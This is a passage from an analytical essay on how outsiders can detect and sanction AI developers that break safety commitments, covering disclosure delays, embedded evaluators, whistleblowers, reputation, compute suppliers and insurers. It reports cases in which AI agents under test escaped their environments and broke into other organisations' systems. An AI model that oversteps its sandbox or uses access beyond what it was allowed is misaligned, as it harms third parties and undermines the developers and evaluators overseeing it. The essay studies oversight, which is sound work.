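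The meaning of "knew" is debatable here. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded sooner based on early signals. So some of its staff knew about the escapes about seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company didn't act on what they knew.

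The Medicare breach took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government had to table in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the Australian agency responsible, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The public learned of the breach on September 23, when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

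OpenAI caused most of that delay, but the agency wasn't in a hurry to publish either. Its head of information security wrote on September 18 that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. He was still checking what had happened, which is a reasonable reason to wait. But a victim who knows about a breach may not make it public.

Anthropic disclosed its cases quickly, six days after finding them, but it had looked for them only after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the intrusions in six, or about one in 23,500. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) adds that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the intrusions before. Hamit is slightly more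 cautious on this point because Anthropic had reached only two of the three organisations.

Irregular, the firm that ran those tests for Anthropic, had also tested Google's Gemini. It told Google about the May intrusions in late July, after the news about Hugging Face, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google informed the three companies and the authorities but said nothing in public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. It confirmed the newspaper's report in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said the intrusions didn't warrant disclosure because they had done no harm, Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports. That may be true, but Google's silence left the public unable to dispute its judgment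 of its own case.

RubyGems noticed the attack on its service immediately and announced it the next day, but didn't know who was behind it. Four months later, three outside researchers traced it to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed this, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. People therefore need to know who was responsible for a breach, as well as that it happened, before they can sanction anyone. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own records or found it and decided not to tell RubyGems. He considers both bad, and they are about equally bad for detection.

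Much of this depended on Hugging Face. Its announcement helped OpenAI connect its own alerts to the break-in, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the publicity preceded Irregular's message to Google. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, several of the other cases might have stayed hidden for much longer.

The table contains only cases that became public, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it. The five we know of could be all there were, or there could have been fifty. The delays in the table are probably also shorter than usual, because an intrusion from May 2026 that surfaces in 2028 isn't in it yet.

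Two independent searches could help estimate how many incidents there are in total, including those nobody has found. Suppose a company finds ten incidents in its own review, outsiders find five, and two are on both lists. The company caught two of the outsiders' five, or 40 percent. If that rate is typical, its ten incidents suggest a total of about 25. Biologists count fish in a lake in roughly this way. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same conspicuous incidents. Outsiders have not yet done enough searching to try this method.

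A deliberate breach would often be harder to find than these accidents. Nobody planned the intrusions or tried to hide them from the company's own staff, and they left traces on other people's computers. A developer that secretly shortens an internal test leaves no such traces.

OpenAI has since given itself deadlines for publishing safety incidents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes a process in which any employee can flag an incident. The company is to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties. A third party may reasonably need time to repair its systems, but this leaves the incidents that matter most to outsiders without a fixed deadline. OpenAI also decides which category a case belongs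 in.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Outsiders who can't see into a company can send somebody in or trust somebody the company has hired. The White House accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but lets each developer choose one. Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, 2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, audit them within a narrow scope and issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit if developers had to hire accredited auditors. Her objection is still right, and it also applies to firms like hers, because their customers pay them.

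There is good evidence from another industry that audits are distorted when companies pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year experiment in which they assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Judging whether an AI model is safe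 is also harder than measuring smoke, which probably gives auditors of AI companies more room to be lenient.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic itself pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate that developer. Some nonprofits may use their own funding, but they still need the company's goodwill if they want to keep their access.

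In September 2026 Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company, the same access as an employee and the right to publish their main findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access. But on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but readers often need the same details to judge a risk that a competitor would like to have.

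The arrangements since then differ a good deal, and they have improved on OpenAI's summer pilot.

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | One researcher from each, accompanied on site, with access to code, documents and some staff | They published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and they couldn't disclose the removals. |
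| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with access close to that of the company's own risk staff | Anthropic can't block publication. It may remove only narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR may say whether it agrees. |

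CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the pilot, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms at Anthropic. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish.

TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. This seems right, because each evaluator gets some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, depending on what the assessment needs. An evaluator with that access can answer the questions it came with but is less likely to find a breach that nobody told it to look for.

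METR's position at Anthropic should raise the chance of detection considerably. But outside reviews take time. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5, which would have been too late to stop a hurried release in September. A company can also decline to renew a voluntary arrangement that has embarrassed it.

The developer most likely to break a rule is also the least likely to invite an evaluator in. Excellent access to four developers out of five doesn't help much if the fifth is the dangerous one. Outsiders could treat a refusal as a warning sign, and if enough of them did, a developer with nothing to hide would want to let evaluators in. Outsiders would first have to agree on what counts as real access, because otherwise a developer that had been refusing could hire a consultant to do a narrow review and claim to have complied.

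### Employees who report a breach

Most breaches inside a company have witnesses, since people have to run the tests and start the training. Suppose 20 employees in the invented example know that the developer skipped the test, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of telling somebody outside. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. If better protection raised each person's chance to 3 percent, the combined chance would be about 46 percent, and the loss needed to deter the developer would fall from about $2.2 billion to under $900 million. In reality the chances aren't independent, because colleagues notice what happens to the first person who speaks up.

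In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company does have to stop employees from passing on secrets that a competitor or a thief could use. But Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, the dismissals have made breaches harder to detect, even if OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals is true.

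Embedded evaluators don't fully solve this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, so readers at least know there is a gap.

California's statute on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. It doesn't clearly protect an engineer who goes to a journalist, a customer or a private evaluator. A prosecutor may therefore hear about a breach while customers, investors and others who could impose a non-coercive sanction know nothing about it.

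## Loss of reputation among customers, investors and staff

When a breach becomes public, the people who deal with the developer can punish it themselves. A reputational sanction is a loss a company suffers because others think worse of it for breaking a rule. If customers, investors, insurers or suppliers change their terms or refuse to deal with the company, the loss is also a market sanction.

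### How a breach turns into a loss

A customer will leave a developer over a breach only if she hears about it, believes the developer was responsible, cares enough to act, and has an acceptable alternative. The same conditions apply to an investor choosing shares or an engineer choosing an employer.

Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer's customers will bring it $5 billion in profit over the next few years, and a newspaper reports that it released its model without finishing the outside test. Of these customers, 80 percent hear the news, 75 percent of those believe it, 20 percent of those care enough to leave, and half of those can find a substitute. The developer then loses 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent, of that profit, which is $300 million and less than the $400 million it gained from the breach. If 30 percent cared enough to leave instead of 20, it would lose $450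 million, more than it gained.

Because these fractions multiply, one weak step can make the whole sanction weak. For frontier developers, the weak step may be whether customers have a better alternative, since loss of reputation puts less pressure on a company when the rest of its industry shares the failing. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems, so a customer who wanted to leave one of these companies for that reason would have found the same fault at its main competitors.

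### How researchers measure the loss

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so a sudden fall after bad news is an estimate of what the news will cost the company. Researchers first subtract the movement of the whole market, which leaves the "abnormal" return. They then subtract fines, compensation and repair costs, and attribute the rest to reputation.

If a hypothetical company worth $100 billion loses 3 percent of its value on a day when the market falls by 1 percent, the news has cost it about $2 billion. If investors expect $300 million in fines and $500 million in repairs, the remaining $1.2 billion counts as lost reputation. This remainder also includes any cost the researchers forgot to subtract, such as stricter regulation in future. Investors may also sell without disapproving of anything, only because they expect customers to leave.

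Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 cases of false accounting that US federal authorities brought from 1978 to 2002. Such cases usually unfold over years, so they added up the abnormal returns on each day when important news came out, from the first sign of trouble to the settlement. Once investors see the true accounts, the shares also lose the value that the false ones had added. This loss isn't a punishment, so the researchers had to subtract it.

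Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) had cleaner data in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. From 2001 to early 2011, the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after finishing it, and published any fine and compensation at the same time, so investors learned everything on one day. Armour and his co-authors started with 341 cases, removed those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked, or coincided with other news, and kept 40. In 26 of these, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had wronged third parties, for example through a bank's weak checks against money laundering.

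For environmental harm, the main study is Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005). According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, 148 of which had documented penalties. The researchers measured abnormal returns over the two days around the first press report.

| Misconduct | Main victims | Average fall in share value | Lost reputation, as a share of the company's value |
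|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts (US) | Investors | 38% | About 25% |
| Financial misconduct (UK, 26 cases) | Customers and investors | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Financial misconduct (UK, 14 cases) | Third parties | None (a rise of 0.2%, well within chance) | None detectable |
| Environmental violations (US) | Mostly third parties | 1.7% after first reports of allegations | Not distinguishable from zero |

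The 38 percent loss is based on the 384 companies with enough data. About a quarter of the loss was a correction of the inflated share price, 9 percent reflected expected legal penalties, and two thirds came from lost reputation. An ordinary false statement probably costs a company much less, because these cases were severe. A third of the companies filed for bankruptcy during the study period, and the sample leaves out investigations that the authorities dropped.

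Across all 40 cases in the British sample, the average reputational loss was about nine times the average fine. Armour and colleagues write in their conclusion that shareholders lost nine times the fines and compensation combined, but their own averages put the total fall in value at about six times that sum and the reputational part at about five times.

The polluters' losses came mostly from legal penalties. According to Mirova, these penalties averaged 2.26 percent of the violator's market value, more than the average share loss of 0.62 percent, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Investors may have expected part of the penalty before the first press report. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but that could have been chance. Share losses were larger when the eventual fine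 was larger, and didn't depend on the type of harm.

The environmental sample ends in 2000, before social media and before many investors screened companies for their environmental record. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with more recent data and found smaller falls in share value and again no significant loss of reputation on average. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent, but it is evidence against the idea that investors have become much less forgiving.

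*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier paper on the same subject, explains why the loss of reputation depends on whom a company harms. An electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer harms the fishermen downstream, but its customers have little reason to punish it because the dumping doesn't make the metal any worse.

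The British evidence on third parties is weaker than the table suggests, because there are only fourteen cases and several were minor. Two banks, for instance, paid £100,000 each for failing to report transactions properly, which seems unlikely to have made customers close their accounts. But the average fine in the third-party cases was larger relative to the company's value than in the others, so the regulator apparently didn't consider them trivial as a group. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that regulatory penalties should be much greater for third-party wrongs.

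All these companies had also broken the law, and in the British and accounting cases a public authority had investigated them. A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment can dispute both the facts and what its promise meant, so it would probably suffer less from a damaged reputation than the companies in these studies did.

### Would reputation protect outsiders from AI?

The share-price studies support an argument against relying on reputation to enforce rules on AI:

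1. Companies lose much of their reputation when they harm customers or investors, and little or none when they harm third parties.
2. The gravest harm a frontier developer could cause by breaking a safety rule would fall mostly on third parties.
3. The customers and investors of AI companies will react much as those in the studies did.
4. So a developer that breaks such a rule will lose too little reputation compared with the danger it creates.

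The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, but a loss that is small as a percentage can be large in dollars. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The $400 million in the invented example is 0.02 percent of that value, and no share-price study could detect a loss that small. With only 14 third-party cases, the British study can't rule out an average loss of about 1.5 percent, which would be $30 billion for Anthropic. So the studies haven't shown that harming third parties damages a company's reputation, but they also haven't ruled out a loss large enough to deter it. A company worth $2 trillion probably also faces temptations much larger than $400 million.

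Customers and investors would die in a pandemic like everybody else, but this does little to weaken the second premise, because a customer who leaves hardly changes her own chance of dying. She gives up a product she likes, and almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Her incentives are close to those of the electroplating company's customers. Leaving after the disaster would be too late to prevent it.

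The third premise is the most doubtful, because customers may also learn something about the product from a breach that endangers outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine mention a similar argument by the economist Mark Cohen, that customers who learn a company has falsified documents or discharged waste may start to doubt the safety of what it sells. The argument is stronger for AI than for metal plating. A bank that lets a developer's AI agents work in its computer systems has good reason to worry if that developer's agents have broken into someone else's systems.

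The threat of losing reputation works less well for rules against misuse. Most customers don't want to build a biological weapon, so missing safeguards don't make the product worse for them, and strict ones may block harmless questions about biology. A developer that loses control of its agents is therefore likely to suffer more damage to its reputation than one that neglects its safeguards against weapons, even if the second is more dangerous.

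### Neighbours, employees and rankings

People who buy nothing from a company can sometimes still put pressure on it. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. In *Social License and Environmental Protection* (2004), they reported that many mills did more than the law required because of pressure from local communities and environmental groups. For example, some spent money to reduce smells that annoyed the neighbours.

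This is good evidence that third parties aren't always powerless. But in related work on the same mills, the three researchers found that tighter regulation and political pressure had caused the large improvements the mills shared. Community pressure added to the effect of the law and helped to explain why some mills then did better than others, though the mills' finances limited how far they went.

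The mills' neighbours also knew which mill smelled and could oppose its next permit, advantages that most potential victims of AI lack. If an AI agent breaks into the computer of someone on another continent, that person has no permit to oppose. Developers do need sites for data centres, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that AI arguably contributed to large gains for Democrats sceptical of data centres in the US midterm elections. But a developer can placate the people next to a data centre with quieter fans or cheaper electricity and still skip every safety test.

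Employees have more power. They often learn of a breach first, and a researcher with rare skills can quickly find another job, while the developer may need months to replace her. In July 2026 researchers put pressure on the industry with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's September essay urging developers to slow down has almost the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The letter may have influenced him, but the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier also gave him reasons to urge a slowdown.

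Staff pressure had a clearer effect at Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later.

Employees don't always use their power for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back. Whether or not the board was right, the staff overturned its attempt to hold a chief executive to account. Many employees of AI companies also own shares or options, so they share in the profit from an early release. And if the people who care most about a safety rule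 resign when the company breaks it, the remaining staff may give the rule less weight.

Safety rankings could help customers and job applicants with the other steps, since few of them have time to read every company's policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. A year earlier, Anthropic had received a C, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+.

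The higher grades may not be due to the ranking, because the institute changed its questions between editions and developers faced other pressure to publish safety policies, including from governments. A company can also improve its grade by publishing more without doing anything differently. Showing that the index changed conduct would require an example of a company that made a significant sacrifice mainly to earn a better grade, and no clear example exists. Customers also have little alternative, because switching from a company with a C to one with a C+ does not get them a safe developer.

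### What happened to revenue after the incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's reported revenue and number of users kept rising after the public learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the reports are right, any customers who left were too few to stop the company growing. The figures don't show that customers were indifferent to the break-in.

Some of the reports relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, so it did not have to publish quarterly accounts. More importantly, nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the break-in. If its revenue rose by 40 percent when it would otherwise have risen by 50, the break-in would have cost it almost 7 percent of the revenue it could have had, but outsiders would have seen only growth. Businesses on annual contracts may also take months to leave, and OpenAI was adding new models at the time, which attracted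 customers.

Researchers would normally deal with this by comparing OpenAI with a similar company that had no incident. But its main competitors had incidents too, so a comparison could show no difference even if the whole industry had lost business.

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it published them in its stock-market listing documents. Moran reports that it took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, about thirteen times the $2.5 billion it took in a year earlier. But Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on July 30, so seven of the nine months came before the public knew. Growth that fast could also hide a very large loss of customers.

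### Whether Anthropic's listing allows a better test

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The Korea Times calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if companies with other large businesses are excluded. Google's parent was already listed when the public learned in September that Gemini had broken into three companies, but it earns so much from advertising that even a serious loss of trust in its AI might hardly move its shares. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX listed in June, but SpaceX also sells rockets, so its shares might react just as little. OpenAI has not yet listed.

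Investors were keen to buy. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had planned. They closed at just over $97 on the first day, although US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The buyers could have known about the break-ins and about the pledge to pause that Anthropic had withdrawn in February, and evidently didn't regard either as disastrous. But both were public before trading began, so there is no share price from before the news to compare with, and the shares might have fetched more without the incidents.

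A proper test of how investors react to a breach needs bad news that surprises them after the listing. The November 30 announcement that Anthropic would delay its next training run doesn't qualify, because investors were reacting to caution, not a breach. An auditor's report in 2027 that the company had skipped a required test would be much more useful.

Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. Armour and his co-authors used 260 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, and Anthropic won't have that much history until late 2027. Researchers could instead subtract the market's movement, as Karpoff, Lee and Martin did, but new shares fluctuate a lot. Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offer price and lost half of that gain by the evening. A reputational loss of 2 percent would be too small to distinguish from such movements. The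 British researchers could average them out across 40 cases, which isn't possible with one company.

The listing may also change how much Anthropic cares about its reputation. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 2 percent fall in the share price would cost them about $3 billion. But they would gain as much from a 2 percent rise after an early release. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and investors who worry about paying for them could punish a long safety delay more than a skipped test.

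Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and would not bend to business pressure. Investors can now hold that statement against him. If Anthropic turned out to have lied to them about its safety tests, they would be victims themselves, and the study of false accounts suggests they might react severely. But a developer that openly announces it will skip a test does not deceive investors, even if it endangers just as many outsiders.

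## Refusal of computing power, insurance and trade

Customers can punish a developer only if many of them leave, but a single company may be enough to exclude one if it controls something the developer can't do without. The public doesn't have to care about the breach or even hear of it. Suppose that, in the invented example, every customer is delighted with the untested model, but the only company that makes suitable chips refuses to sell the developer any more. The $400 million from the early release wouldn't make up for having no next model.

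A supplier whose contract with an AI developer entitles it to the outside tester's report avoids most of the obstacles that keep the developer's customers from punishing a breach. Its decision to punish one then depends on whether it is willing to lose a very large customer.

### Chips and data centres

The argument for relying on compute suppliers is that few companies provide the chips and data centres needed for frontier training, that these companies can identify their largest users, and that they would refuse to serve a developer that broke a safety rule.

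The supply of compute is concentrated, though some parts are more so than others. The market shares in the table are estimates by the research organizations TrendForce (chipmaking, mid-2025), Epoch AI (computing capacity, January 2026) and Synergy Research Group (cloud spending, 2025).

| What frontier training needs | Main suppliers | Could they single out one developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest patterns on chips | ASML alone | No, because it sells to chipmakers |
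| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC, with about 70 percent of contract chipmaking and nearly all leading AI chips | Only a developer that designs its own chips |
| AI chips | Nvidia, with over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, then Google and Amazon | Yes, if they also control resale and rental |
| Rented data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with over 60 percent of cloud spending, then Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Yes |

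ASML has no competitor for its best chipmaking machines, but it can't cut off one developer's compute without cutting off everyone else who buys from the same chipmaker. A cloud company can easily refuse one customer, but that customer can go to another cloud company. Suppose four cloud companies could each serve the developer in the invented example, and each had an independent 70 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse would be 0.7^4, or about 24 percent. The chance could be higher because the companies would watch each other, but each would also know that it could win the whole contract if the other three refused.

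Some developers also supply their own computing power. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so hardly anyone could refuse to supply it except the companies that help make the chips. A developer that already owns its chips can keep using them after a refusal, so the refusal would affect only later models.

Suppliers can identify large users fairly easily, because they negotiate large contracts individually. But to learn whether a developer finished a safety test, they would need the tester's report, or at least a rule requiring the developer to disclose a breach.

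The claim that suppliers would refuse is much weaker. Anthropic's computing commitments of nearly $900 billion are future revenue for its suppliers. Many suppliers also own part of their customers. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. If such a supplier refused to serve either developer, it would lose sales and damage its own investment.

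An investor has a reason to care about safety, since a disaster could make its shares worthless. It might also get a warning taken seriously when an outsider couldn't. But it also profits from an early release, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so its incentives are much like the developer's.

We should expect suppliers to be too lenient with developers they own and too strict with developers they compete against. Google, for example, sells computing capacity to Anthropic and also sells its own models. If Google refused to supply Anthropic over an alleged breach of the rules, it would profit from slowing Anthropic down, so people would reasonably wonder whether the breach was real.

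Cloud companies do sometimes enforce their terms against a customer over harm to outsiders. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about five weeks. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Cutting off a frontier developer would be far more expensive than either decision, since Parler was a tiny customer and Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military.

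To extend the invented example, suppose a cloud company earns $3 billion a year in profit from the developer. If the company refused to serve the developer for a year, it would lose all of that profit to punish a breach worth $400 million to the developer. The developer can work this out, so it may not believe the threat. A one-month suspension would be more credible because it would cost the cloud company only $250 million. If the delay cost the developer $500 million, skipping the test would no longer be profitable.

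A supplier that withheld computing power it had promised would be in breach of contract unless the contract gave it the right to suspend service. Long-term contracts therefore make exclusion harder unless they contain a safety clause from the start. If the clause suspended service automatically when a tester reported a violation, the supplier would also not have to make the difficult decision to cut off a customer at the time. It is unclear why a supplier would insist on such a clause if its competitors offered contracts without one.

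### What insurers could and couldn't do

An insurer has a financial reason to care whether a developer finished testing a model, because the insurer pays if the model harms somebody. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured, because preventing explosions saved it money. An AI insurer could ask for an outside tester's report before offering cover, charge more if the results were worrying, and refuse to pay for harm from a model released before testing was complete.

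Refusing to insure a developer is non-coercive, because an insurer doesn't owe anyone a policy. But developers buy liability insurance because courts can make them pay damages. If nobody could sue them, they would have little reason to want it. Some lenders and business customers require insurance, but often because they too worry about lawsuits.

So far, insurers have mostly moved towards excluding AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Two months earlier, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its version then. One of Berkley's exclusions applied to any actual or alleged use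 of AI.

Exclusions this broad don't enforce any safety rule. If a developer loses its insurance cover whether or not it finishes the test, the loss gives it no reason to finish. A refusal can influence a developer only if complying would restore what the refusal took away.

A few specialists do sell conditional cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, wants companies to pass an audit against its safety standard and then buy insurance for their AI agents. This is closer to the boiler inspectors' method, but it is better suited to a business that uses an AI customer service agent than to a company that trains frontier models. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy gave a lower figure. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and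 Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

One difficulty with insuring AI is that many customers can have losses at the same time. Insurers can survive a large loss at one company because most of their other customers won't have one that year. But if thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers also have very little past data for estimating how often this would happen.

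A disaster whose damage exceeds the developer's assets creates a different problem, which economists call judgment-proofness. In the earlier illustration, skipping the test added half a percentage point to the probability of a disaster that would cause $200 billion in damage, so the expected harm was $1 billion. If the developer has assets of $50 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, so their own expected loss is 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million. An insurer covering the whole risk would have to charge at least $1 billion. That insurance would save the owners only $250 million, and the rest of the benefit would go to the victims, so the owners would rather stay uninsured. They would also rather skip the test, because the $400 million they gain by skipping it in this example is more than their expected loss.

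Even a developer with a market value of $2 trillion might be unable to pay for such a disaster, because most of that value consists of investors' hopes for future profits, which the disaster would probably destroy. Insurers couldn't easily cover the loss either. The broker Aon estimated the capital of all the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, at a little over $700 billion in 2025, and they also need that capital for hurricanes and earthquakes.

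Governments can make insurance compulsory for AI developers, as the United States does for nuclear power stations. Insurers would then have real influence over which models were released, but only because the law forbade developers to operate without insurance.

### Refusals for other reasons

Companies and governments whose aims have little to do with safety also have the power to refuse. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, and proposed to end access on November 12. SpaceX had just completed its purchase of Cursor's owner for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, 2026).

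OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) attributes the refusal to a lack of trust. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI added that it had a new level of responsibility to make sure customers used its Astra model within those terms.

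These are respectable reasons, but OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted Cursor to compete with coding products such as OpenAI's Codex, and that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive tool. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and OpenAI might have made the same decision with only one of them.

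The refusal was also poorly matched to the offence. OpenAI accused Musk's other companies of breaking its terms, but it praised Cursor and acknowledged that programmers who used its models through Cursor would be most affected. Those programmers had not broken the terms, although IDC notes that they could still reach supported OpenAI models by paying for access directly. OpenAI could refuse because a clause gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. A safety clause could work in the same way, and the company holding it could use it just as selectively.

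The US Defense Department, a customer of Anthropic, punished the company for keeping its own rules. Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and held that a private vendor shouldn't dictate how the military operates. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), President Trump responded in February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had reserved for foreign adversaries. All military contractors had to cut commercial ties with it.

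TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic stood to lose a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and warned that the designation could cost it billions in business. Anthropic kept the restrictions and sued.

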